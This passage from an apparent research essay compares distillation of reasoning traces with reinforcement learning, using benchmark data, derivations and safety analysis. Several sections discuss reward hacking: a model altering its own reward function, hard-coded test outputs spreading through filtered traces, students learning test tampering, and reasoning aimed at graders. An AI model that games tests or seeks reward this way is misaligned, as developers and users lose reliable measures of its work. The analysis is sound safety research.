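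For students, much depends on what the traces contain. Traces of competition mathematics show a model looking for missing lemmas, while agent traces show repeated searches for missing files, permissions and tools, which are much closer to the case that worries Gillen. A fair test would give a student a task where an unauthorised resource would help, and would keep anything like that resource out of its training traces. If the student goes after the resource about as often as an equally capable reward-trained model, planning has generalised in the way Gillen expects. If it rarely does, but still overcomes other new obstacles, MacDermott's picture of recombined habits fits better.

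### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has a similar doubt about imitation but starts from a different premise. Turner has argued since 2022 that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that it is generally not what a reward-trained model seeks. R1-Zero increasingly rechecked its work as training went on, which fits this account because nothing in the training required it to reason about its score.

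Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* distinguishes reward-seeking, which is pursuing the score for its own sake, from finding unintended solutions to a task. Models often find unintended solutions, and most reward hacking is of this kind. As evidence on reward-seeking, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards altering its own reward function, which it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials. However, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, because language models already understand the idea of reward when reinforcement learning begins. If such a model happens to reason about its reward and then succeeds, the update strengthens that reasoning too.

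Critics doubt that the distinction is so clear. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's argument that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. A commenter on Turner's post thought that OpenAI's o3 showed something in between. The model seemed to aim at "solving the task", by a standard closer to the grader's than to the user's, and sometimes pursued this in odd ways that training had never rewarded. The commenter thought this probably applied only in certain kinds of coding work, in which case it would fall short of a goal that persists across tasks.

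On Turner's account, reward matters because it selects which computations to strengthen, so a developer who already has those computations written out can strengthen them without reward. Suppose a trace shows the teacher setting a subgoal, reaching a dead end and going back. The student can better predict when the trace will turn back if it tracks the subgoal and whether the current approach is making progress, so SFT strengthens whatever in the student does this tracking. If a trace shows the teacher working out what the grader will check, SFT likewise strengthens whatever in the student helps predict that reasoning. On this view, the student's safety depends on what its traces contain, and training without reward offers little protection in itself.

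Copying traces trains a student directly in long chains of thought, which removes a protection that ordinary text prediction may provide. One participant in Gillen's thread observed that a model trained only to produce its next word in one short step gets no such direct training, and called this the central safety property developers currently rely on.

Training a student on the text of a computation may still not teach it the computation. *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action*, a comment on an experiment in which honest training examples made a model cheat more, separates the effects of what a model writes in its reasoning and why it writes it. Reinforcement learning tends to strengthen the processes that produced the text, because they were the model's own. SFT makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of the teacher's text, so a student might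 learn only that "wait" tends to follow a long calculation, without learning to check anything.

A student's task can also be harder than that of the process that produced its training text. The same participant in Gillen's thread gave the example of text in which a weakly scrambled version of a message comes before the message itself. A simple program scrambled the message, but a model that predicts the text in order has to unscramble it, which is harder than scrambling it. Another commenter doubted that current models could do this if the scrambling were strong. Knowing how a teacher produced its text is therefore not enough to tell us how the student will produce it.

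Some experimental evidence suggests that reward mainly selects among patterns a model already has. *Select and Improve*, a 2026 study, applied reinforcement learning to models that already used more than one style of reasoning. The training problems were of two types, mixed 50–50, 75–25 or 90–10. In each case, accuracy became nearly perfect, and the share of "forward" reasoning closely matched the share of problems that suited it. The models had learned which style to use for which problem. The task was artificial, a form of arithmetic with only eleven numbers, so the study does not rule out that reinforcement learning can create new patterns in large models. But it suggests that fine-tuning on traces can supply the patterns that later rewards make common. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* similarly argues that such fine-tuning helps set the starting point for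 reinforcement learning, which then has a "rich-get-richer" dynamic.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to suggest when rewards would favour reasoning about the reward itself. The model compares attempts that reason about the grader with attempts that rely on task-specific skills. Reasoning about the grader takes over if it scores better from the start or improves faster. Varied training helps it further if the habit transfers between tasks at least as well as the task-specific skills do. The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments on real language models. These would start by using SFT to make reasoning about reward common, because waiting for reinforcement learning to discover it would take too much compute. The plan assumes that SFT can instil the habit. A student trained only on traces would not undergo selection by reward, but it could pick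 up the habit from a teacher that had.

Turner's account would gain support if students trained on traces containing reasoning about graders used such reasoning to choose their actions on new tasks, while students trained on otherwise similar traces without it did not. Researchers could also alter a student's reasoning partway through and see whether its answer changes to match. If no alteration changed the answer, the student would have learned the teacher's words without the computation behind them.

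## What students gain from copied reasoning

Copying reasoning traces greatly improves a student's scores on problems with checkable answers. In DeepSeek's tests, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, close to the score of the 671-billion-parameter model that wrote its traces. The cause of such gains is less clear. The student may learn the teacher's problem-solving methods, or a way of writing that makes better use of abilities it already had.

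### DeepSeek's six students

Most of DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 training examples concerned mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* reports about 395,000 examples in mathematics, 211,000 in code, 20,000 in science and logic, and 178,000 on general topics. The code examples were the longest, averaging 7,436 tokens, compared with 6,094 in mathematics and 1,420 on general topics. DeepSeek removed reasoning that reached wrong answers, mixed languages, or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Most examples had a single question and response, so they offered little practice in longer conversations.

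These students' reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of R1, taken after the first of its two rounds of reinforcement learning, though people usually describe the students as distilled from R1. The intermediate version scored 74.0% on AIME 2024, while the finished R1 scored 79.8%.

Five of the students began as base models: Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The sixth was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning would raise the students' scores substantially, but left this to other researchers.

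The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on a single attempt. MATH-500 consists of competition problems, most of them easier than AIME problems. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The last column is a rating on the scale of Codeforces, a programming contest site.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
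|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
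| Version that wrote the traces | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 1687 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, then a leading general model. On science questions, it scored much lower than GPT-4o and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The 32-billion-parameter student nearly equalled its teacher in mathematics and programming contests but trailed it by almost nine points in science. Science questions depend more on stored knowledge, and a smaller model can store less of it.

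### Copying compared with direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-parameter model could have reached this level without a teacher. It gave the same base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. At 512 attempts per step, as for R1-Zero, this came to over five million attempts. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 25.6 points below the student trained on the teacher's traces. It also scored lower on GPQA Diamond (55.0% against 62.1%) and LiveCodeBench (40.2% against 57.2%).

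Smaller models gained even less from direct reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's early experiments. Models with 7 and 16 billion parameters wrote longer and more repetitive responses without getting meaningfully better at the AIME. A 7-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics did improve, reaching 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version. One likely reason distillation helps small models more is that the traces supply solutions they would rarely or never find, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen only solutions that a model sometimes finds by itself.

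The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, while creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000. Copying therefore takes little compute for a developer that already has a good teacher, but someone has to train that teacher with reinforcement learning first.

A much smaller dataset can be enough. For *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected all 920 AIME problems they could find from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 answer each one once. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B for five passes on all the responses, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. They compared the fine-tuned model with three models that other groups had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning, using between 8,000 and 57,000 problems.

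| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2025, at least one success in eight | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.8 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 1.9 |
| SimpleRL | 27.3 | 10.2 | 28.1 | 5.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 41.9 | 33.3 | 53.4 | 20.9 |
| DAPO | 50.6 | 32.9 | 51.7 | 13.8 |
| Copied 920 traces | 61.2 | 50.0 | 74.7 | 34.6 |

HMMT is another high-school competition. Both it and AIME 2025 took place after Qwen2.5 was released, so the base model could not have memorised their problems. The base model solved only 27.9% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in eight attempts, whereas the student solved an average of 50.0% in a single attempt. Training on the traces therefore did more than make the base model's occasional successes reliable, unless the base model would have solved many more problems with far more attempts.

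*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite ranking, with DAPO outperforming a distilled model built on the same Qwen2.5-32B base. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and two other mathematics sets, Minerva and MATH-500, which leave less room for the long exploratory reasoning that helps on the AIME. The results also depended on which questions the teacher answered. A 0.5-billion-parameter student gained from traces on one set of harder problems, but not from traces on 1,000 AIME questions.

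Details of the reward can also determine the outcome of such comparisons. DAPO scored 68.0% on MATH-500 in tests by Hu, Lu and colleagues, slightly below its base model. Its training problems all had whole-number answers, and in one case it correctly worked out a fraction but then submitted a whole number.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more closely matched comparison in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter base model with either SFT on traces or GRPO, using the same questions, batch size, maximum response length and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while the results on general abilities were mixed. They caution that the two runs used different amounts of computation and that GRPO is sensitive to reward design. On hard problems, copying a strong teacher has usually beaten direct reinforcement learning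 for models of up to 32 billion parameters, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule.

### Distilled students in 2026

Newer students reach similar scores with far less data. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematical traces, about a fortieth of what DeepSeek used. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 66.0%, close to the 69.7% of DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student, and it scored higher than that student on GPQA Diamond (63.3% against 59.1%). Replacing the traces from its teacher, Qwen3-32B, with traces from R1 gave similar results, so most of the traces' value did not depend on the particular teacher. Better base models therefore probably explain a good deal of the improvement since 2025.

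Small models in general have also advanced. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) began with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 62.5% on AIME 2024 and 55.0% on AIME 2026. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student had scored 55.5% on AIME 2024. The Qwen3 scores don't show how much copied traces contributed.

DeepSeek's students are now well behind the best open models of comparable size. Hariri and colleagues tested models on 186 problems from five contests held in 2025 and 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion parameters, made 80 attempts at each problem, and a scoring procedure with no access to the answers picked one to submit. The submitted answer was correct for 86.6% of the problems, and at least one of the 80 attempts was correct for 94.6%. These scores result from several training methods and extra computation at the time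 of use. They are the standard that distilled students now have to meet, but they do not show how far copying alone can go.

### Style and method

If students need only the outward form of reasoning, a weaker model that imitates it should teach them nearly as well as R1 does. Lippmann and Yang (2025) tested this in *Style over Substance*. They first analysed 17,000 successful traces and identified four kinds of turning point: noticing an error ("Wait"), checking a result ("Let me check"), trying another approach ("What if") and combining ideas ("Now I see how"). About 96% of the traces contained at least three of the four kinds.

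They then instructed GPT-4o, which had no special training in reasoning, to write traces with these turning points. They collected 18,242 of these imitations that ended in correct answers and matched them with as many traces from R1. They also made a version of the imitations that ended in wrong answers, and a set with the correct answers but no traces. They trained three instruction-tuned models on each set for five passes.

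| Training data | Llama 3B, MATH-500 | Ministral 8B, MATH-500 | Qwen 32B, MATH-500 | Qwen 32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 | 16.7 |
| Answers without traces | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 | 20.0 |
| Imitations with wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 | 26.7 |
| Imitations with correct answers | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 | 46.7 |
| R1's traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 | 53.3 |

The imitations produced most of the gain. On the AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 16.7% to 46.7% after learning from GPT-4o's traces, although GPT-4o itself solved only 16.7% of the problems when it followed the same instructions. The student can't have inherited an ability that its teacher lacked. Filtering for correct answers made the traces better than GPT-4o's usual work, but the training must also have drawn on abilities the student already had. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the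 student went from 5 solved problems to 14, and the two-problem gap between R1's traces and the imitations could easily be chance. The 5.6-point lead for R1's traces on MATH-500 is more reliable.

The title *Style over Substance* suggests a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. Lippmann and Yang count the length of a trace and the frequency of backtracking as style, but a trace that backtracks usually contains a real second attempt. They also say they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning, because even the traces with wrong answers contained correct reasoning until the end. A purer test of style would use traces with many turning points but meaningless steps between them.

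Hu, Lu and colleagues prevented their student from writing words such as "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "alternatively" and "but". Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about the level of DAPO, while its score on the easier MATH-500 fell only from 93.8% to 91.7%. The student sometimes expressed the same doubts and changes of approach in Chinese instead.

They also had GPT-4o count two habits in the responses. On AIME 2024, attempts from a new angle fell from 7.9 to 4.4 per response, and reflections on the student's own progress fell from 7.6 to 4.6. Both habits persisted, so they did not depend entirely on the words that usually expressed them. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the awkwardness of writing without "but". These results fit the earlier finding by Kou and colleagues that models can get much better at mathematics without using "wait".

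Experiments by Ren and colleagues give the best evidence that students can learn a procedure. The researchers removed the exploratory thinking from their 20,480 traces and kept the polished step-by-step solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 17.0% on AIME 2024 when trained on these solutions, against 66.0% with the full traces. Most of the higher score therefore depended on the trial and error that preceded the solutions.

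Next they replaced the mathematical traces with traces about Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Playing it well requires trying combinations, checking them and backing up, but almost no mathematical knowledge. The same base model rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024, from 37.5% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. Programming traces raised its AIME score to 60.3%. The game contains no contest mathematics for the student to memorise, so the improvement must come from the way of working. The experiment doesn't show whether the student learned this way of working from scratch or became more likely to use one it had already met in pre-training.

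A student does not need the teacher's exact words, because much of the value lies in the procedure. *TraceForge* (2026) describes earlier work in which traces reconstructed by another model were better training material than answers alone, and sometimes better than the original traces. The reconstructed traces worked less well for coding, where their style and format were a poor fit. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that a trace with a correct answer can still be a poor example if it skips steps, adds needless detail or uses expressions unfamiliar to the student.

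### How students spend their effort

A good problem-solver must also judge how much thought a problem needs. In 2025, de Varda and colleagues found that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning wrote longer traces for problems that took people longer to solve. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), Hu, Peng and colleagues asked whether DeepSeek's students had inherited this pattern. The first Chinese idiom in the title refers to someone who tried to copy the elegant walk of the people of Handan and forgot how to walk normally.

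The study used 448 problems in arithmetic, logic, relations between objects and everyday causes, with reaction times from human participants. For each model, it measured the correlation between the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens and the logarithm of the human reaction time. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two logarithms had an exact, increasing linear relation, and 0 that they had no linear relation. The correlation was 0.640 for R1, and averaged 0.341 for the six students and 0.534 for six instruction-tuned models from the same families. Across problems, the students' token use also resembled R1's less closely (0.32) than the instruction-tuned models' did (0.39), although this difference could be due to chance.

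Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that the students copied the length of the teacher's reasoning but did not learn when longer reasoning is useful. They attribute this to SFT, which provides no signal about which steps mattered. They also report that students needed about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the instruction-tuned models, and infer that students lengthen their reasoning by a fixed factor whatever the difficulty. But they calculated the factor from each model's average, which cannot show whether the students lengthened their reasoning equally on easy and hard problems.

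Their comparison also doesn't show that distillation destroyed a pattern the students once had. They call the instruction-tuned models the students' "base models", but only the 70-billion-parameter student started from the version they tested. The others started from models without instruction tuning, whose correlations nobody measured. The study included no small model that had learned to write long reasoning traces through reinforcement learning, so R1's advantage could come from its size as well as its training.

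The students also became more accurate. On average, they answered 90.0% of the problems correctly, compared with 85.7% for the instruction-tuned models. On syllogisms, they answered 96.4% correctly, compared with 83.9%. A student that allocates effort poorly is expensive to run, and the poor allocation suggests that it has not copied the teacher's whole way of working, but this is not evidence that its reasoning is useless.

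### When the gains extend to new subjects

A 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues popularised the slogan that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Ren and colleagues point out that that paper used synthetic tasks and no long reasoning traces. They first reproduced a later version of the finding. After one pass over the mathematical traces, the 14-billion-parameter model was much better at mathematics but only slightly better at programming and science, and it was worse at following instructions.

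When training continued for eight passes, many scores outside mathematics fell at first, and stopping then would have suggested that the traces taught only mathematics. Those scores later recovered and rose above their starting point. By the end, the model had improved from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA Diamond, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

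Responses grew much longer early in training, when the model explored one unproductive path after another, and later shortened as accuracy recovered. Correct responses also came to contain more checking. The model apparently picked up the most visible feature of the traces, their length, before it learned to use it well. Some students may therefore look like mere imitators only because their training ended too soon.

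For a fixed amount of training, repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With 640 updates of the same size, a model that saw about 2,500 examples eight times scored 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one that saw 20,480 examples once scored 48.0%. Clear overfitting, in which performance falls because the model fits its examples too closely, appeared mainly when Ren and colleagues doubled the number of passes and kept a high learning rate throughout. Quality also mattered, as training on short human-written solutions of uneven quality to the same problems lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%.

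More training does not help every student. Given identical traces, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved less than the one with 14 billion. The model with 1.7 billion gained little or got worse on every test, and continued to write very long responses. This is the best evidence in the study that students merely imitate the traces, but it applies to weak students. A student's strength also depends on more than its size. InternLM2.5, with 20 billion parameters, went from 1.7% to 16.7% on AIME 2024 with the mathematical traces, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 12.0% to 47.7%. Countdown traces raised InternLM2.5 only to 2.3%, perhaps because it lacked mathematical knowledge on which to use the procedure.

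DeepSeek's student with 1.5 billion parameters did better than this pattern might suggest, but it had about 40 times as many examples and started from a model that specialised in mathematics. Weak students also struggle with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) applied this method to models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. When the models answered without a separate thinking phase, all three improved on GPQA Diamond, but only the largest ended up scoring better than guessing. Before training, they had often run out of space without giving an answer, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish.

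The transfer is also uneven, since the same training that improved reasoning made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

### How much of the teacher's ability carries over

The development of R1 included the closest test of whether a student can acquire all of its teacher's ability. DeepSeek fine-tuned its 671-billion-parameter base model on the same 800,000 examples that it used for the six smaller students. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this model scored 78.1% on AIME 2024, 71.2% on GPQA Diamond and 64.6% on LiveCodeBench before its own round of reinforcement learning. The version that generated the traces scored 74.0%, 70.7% and 63.5%. A student with the teacher's size and pre-training therefore matched the teacher on these tests through SFT alone. Removing incorrect solutions from the traces may even have improved its scores slightly.

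"The student inherits the capability" is therefore a fair description when the student has the knowledge and size to use what it copies. For a good student with 32 billion parameters, it holds in contest mathematics and less fully in science. For the weakest students, it is mostly false. "Inherits" can also overstate the teacher's contribution, because GPT-4o's imitation traces brought out an ability in the student that GPT-4o did not have. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short problems with known answers. It shows that students acquire goal-directed skill at such tasks, but it is only weak evidence about the long projects with unforeseen obstacles that concern Barnett and Gillen.

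## Whether copying removes outcome-based optimisation

A student that copies traces never receives a reward, but what it learns still depends on whether the teacher's attempts succeeded or failed. Reinforcement learning used those outcomes to train the teacher, and most developers use outcomes again to choose which of the teacher's traces the student sees. Selecting traces by outcome is closely related to reinforcement learning, and when a model trains on its own selected traces, the two methods give nearly the same update.

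### What a filter does to the traces

For a question $x$, let $\pi_T(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher writes the complete trace $y$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the student does. If the developer keeps only traces that pass a check, the remaining traces follow the distribution

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes}]}{P_T(x)}, \qquad P_T(x) = \sum_{y \text{ passes}} \pi_T(y \mid x).$$

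The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a trace that passes and 0 for any other, and $P_T(x)$ is the teacher's pass rate on the question. Leaving aside the division by length, the average SFT loss on these traces is

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + \text{a constant},$$

which is lowest when the student's distribution equals $q$. The student's target is therefore the teacher's behaviour reweighted by its results. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the same result for any positive reward, whether the traces come from the model in training or from another one.

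Suppose a teacher model, given a programming problem, writes an honest solution, guesses at a plausible one, or hard-codes the outputs needed to pass the tests.

| Method | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Passes per 100 attempts | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 50% | 0.6 | 30 | 57% |
| Guess | 30% | 0.1 | 3 | 6% |
| Hard-coded outputs | 20% | 1.0 | 20 | 38% |

Of every 100 attempts, 53 pass, and 20 of those are hard-coded. Keeping only the passing attempts therefore raises the share of hard-coding from 20% to about 38%, even though the student received no reward. In general, filtering multiplies a method's share by the ratio of its pass rate to the average pass rate. For hard-coding, that ratio is 1.0/0.53, or about 1.9.

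If the student uses the three methods in these new proportions on similar problems, and each method passes as often as before, the student will pass 72% of the time, compared with the teacher's 53%. Hard-coding accounts for almost 18 of the 19 points gained, which a developer who looked only at the score would not see.

A single round of filtering can multiply a behaviour's share by at most $1/P_T$, so a trick that the teacher uses once in a million attempts would appear at most about twice in a million after this filter. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In the earlier example of training with a KL penalty, a response that started with a probability of one in a million could become almost certain.

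The limit is much weaker on hard problems. Suppose a teacher hard-codes the outputs in 2% of its attempts at a problem and makes an honest attempt in the other 98%, of which 1% succeed. About two thirds of the traces that pass the filter are then hard-coded. Developers collected the traces in some datasets by sampling each problem until one attempt passed, which gives hard problems the same weight as easy ones.

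A filter can also reduce cheating. If hidden tests caught 95% of the hard-coded programs in the table, their share after filtering would fall to about 3%. The effect depends on whether the check can tell the methods apart. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), about 1.2% of the traces from OpenAI's o4-mini that remained after filtering contained reward hacking.

### When a model copies itself

Now suppose that the traces come from the current version of the student, so that $\pi_T = \pi_\theta$, and write $P$ for its pass rate on a question. The gradient $\nabla$ of a quantity is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise that quantity fastest. Since $\nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, the average SFT update on the filtered traces is

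$$\sum_{y \text{ passes}} \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{P}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{y \text{ passes}} \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{P}\,\nabla P = \nabla \log P.$$

If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is $P$, so the update is $\nabla P$. On any one problem, the two updates point in the same direction and differ only by the factor $1/P$.

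*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this result and extends it to other algorithms. Each algorithm optimises an increasing function of the pass rate, and that function determines how much weight each problem gets. The weight for GRPO in the table below assumes very large groups of attempts.

| Method | Quantity it raises | Weight at a 1% pass rate | Weight at 50% | Weight at 99% |
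|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, the basic algorithm | $P$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SFT on the model's own passing traces | $\log P$ | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{P}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |

The factor can depend on what the sum of updates is divided by. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if two of 16 attempts at a problem pass, dividing the sum of the two successful updates by 16 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, while dividing it by two gives an approximation of $\nabla \log P$ that improves with the number of attempts. Keeping every passing trace is close to the first rule, and keeping the same number of traces for each problem is close to the second. The paper recommends the second rule for reinforcement learning because it gives hard problems more weight. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions, and note that for a flexible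 enough model they all have the same optimum, at which every answer passes.

Penalising failures, as reinforcement learning does, makes no difference to the average update when a model trains on its own attempts. The probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of the passing traces already lowers that of the others. Most algorithms subtract the average reward from each attempt's score, which mainly makes the update less noisy.

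The equivalence requires traces from the current model. After one update, the saved traces come from a slightly older version, and the equivalence weakens as training on them continues. To keep it, a developer has to sample, filter and fine-tune repeatedly. Several established methods, such as STaR and ReST, do roughly this with a language model's own outputs. If each new student in the programming example reproduced the filtered mixture perfectly and then served as the next teacher, the share of hard-coding would be 38% after one round, 52% after two and 84% after five. Repeated filtering is effectively reinforcement learning, and it likewise tends to find whatever passes most reliably.

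### When a student copies a different model

DeepSeek's students went through only one round, and their traces came from a much larger model. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, relate this case to reinforcement learning too. They argue that SFT on selected examples raises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the proof, which rests on the fact that $u \ge 1 + \log u$ for every positive number $u$. Taking $u = \pi_\theta/\pi_T$ gives

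$$\sum_{y \text{ passes}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \sum_{y \text{ passes}} \pi_T(y \mid x)\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)}\right).$$

The left side is the student's pass rate. On the right side, training can change only the sum of $\pi_T \log \pi_\theta$ over passing traces, which filtered SFT raises. Lowering the SFT loss therefore raises a lower bound on the student's pass rate.

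The lower bound is useful only if the student is already close to the teacher. Suppose the student gives each token half the probability that the teacher gives it. Over 5,355 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's examples, the logarithm of the ratio is about −3,700, so the bound is a large negative number and gives no information about the pass rate. If the teacher passes a question 53% of the time and the student reproduces the filtered traces perfectly, the bound guarantees a pass rate of 87% on that question, when the true rate is 100%. The title of Qin and Springenberg's paper is therefore accurate for a model that trains on its own successes. It is somewhat overstated for a small student of a large teacher, because SFT in that case is still imitation of traces selected by their results.

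Even if the traces were not filtered for correct answers, outcomes would still influence the student, because they also shaped the teacher. Hu, Lu and colleagues kept R1's wrong answers in their 920 traces, and their student still outperformed three models trained directly by reinforcement learning.

A method from Sakana AI makes this influence more direct. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher both the problem and its solution and trained it to write an explanation connecting them. The reward increased with the probability that a separate small model assigned to the correct solution when given the explanation. An explanation that merely repeated the solution would have scored well, so Cetin and colleagues subtracted a penalty for steps to which the small model would have assigned a low probability given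 only the question.

They then fine-tuned other models on the explanations without further editing. With 1,000 examples, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 60.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 46.7% for one trained on 1,000 processed traces from a much larger reasoning model. With 17,000 examples, the scores were 66.7% and 63.3%, a difference of only one problem out of 30. The students never received a reward, but reinforcement learning had optimised their training text for its effect on a model like them. An argument that SFT is safe because the student's outputs never affect its own training would apply here too, despite this optimisation.

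### What the student does without

Copying removes some parts of reinforcement learning. A student trained on finished traces does not explore, so if it happens to find an unintended way to pass, no update makes the student more likely to use it again.

The student can still learn methods from traces that it would never have found by exploring, which probably helps explain the gains of small students. These methods can include cheating. A small student that might never discover how to tamper with a test program can learn how from a trace.

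SFT also does not penalise the student's failures. This matters more in distillation than when a model trains on its own outputs, because the student's typical failures may be absent from the teacher's traces. Raising the probability of those traces lowers the probability of everything else, but SFT cannot specifically target the student's worst recurring errors.

Finally, nobody corrects the student on its own attempts, which causes the exposure bias described earlier. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. It compares reinforcement learning to playing many games without a coach and learning only who won.

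Researchers have developed methods that restore some of these missing parts. In doing so, they bring distillation closer to reinforcement learning.

### Using the teacher's failures

Rejection sampling throws away failed traces, which cost as much to generate as successful ones. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, propose a method called Reinforcement Distillation that uses both. They began with ordinary SFT of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 78,000 correct traces from an open collection of R1's mathematical work. They then took 53,000 problems for which the collection held both a correct trace $y^+$ and a failed one $y^-$, and trained the model to lower

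$$-\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{|y^-|},$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a trace. With $\alpha$ at 0 this is SFT again. A higher $\alpha$ pushes failed traces down harder, and at 1 the two terms have equal weight.

With SFT alone, the model stopped improving after about five passes over the data. Adding the failures then raised its score from 80.4% to 83.1% on MATH-500 and from 21.9% to 28.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on about 800,000 examples, scored 83.2% and 28.3% in the same tests.

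Strong penalties made training unstable. When the learning rate was too high and the weights were equal, the probabilities of correct and failed traces fell together and accuracy collapsed. A failed trace usually shares notation, problem setup and many sound steps with a correct one, so penalising the failed trace also makes the correct one less likely. The log-probability of a failed trace can also fall without limit, whereas *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* notes that an objective without failed examples has a maximum and is therefore stable. Setting $\alpha$ below 1 kept most of the benefit and reduced the risk.

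These failures are still the teacher's, so the student gets no information about its own mistakes. It learns to avoid the ones R1 made, some of which the student might never have made.

*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) goes further and reuses the teacher's training history. During reinforcement learning, a teacher makes many attempts, called rollouts. The developer normally discards them and later generates a new set of traces from the finished model. Generating rollouts took 87% of the energy used to post-train one open model, OLMo 3 32B Think, according to earlier work the paper cites. The saved record also includes each attempt's score and the probability the teacher gave it.

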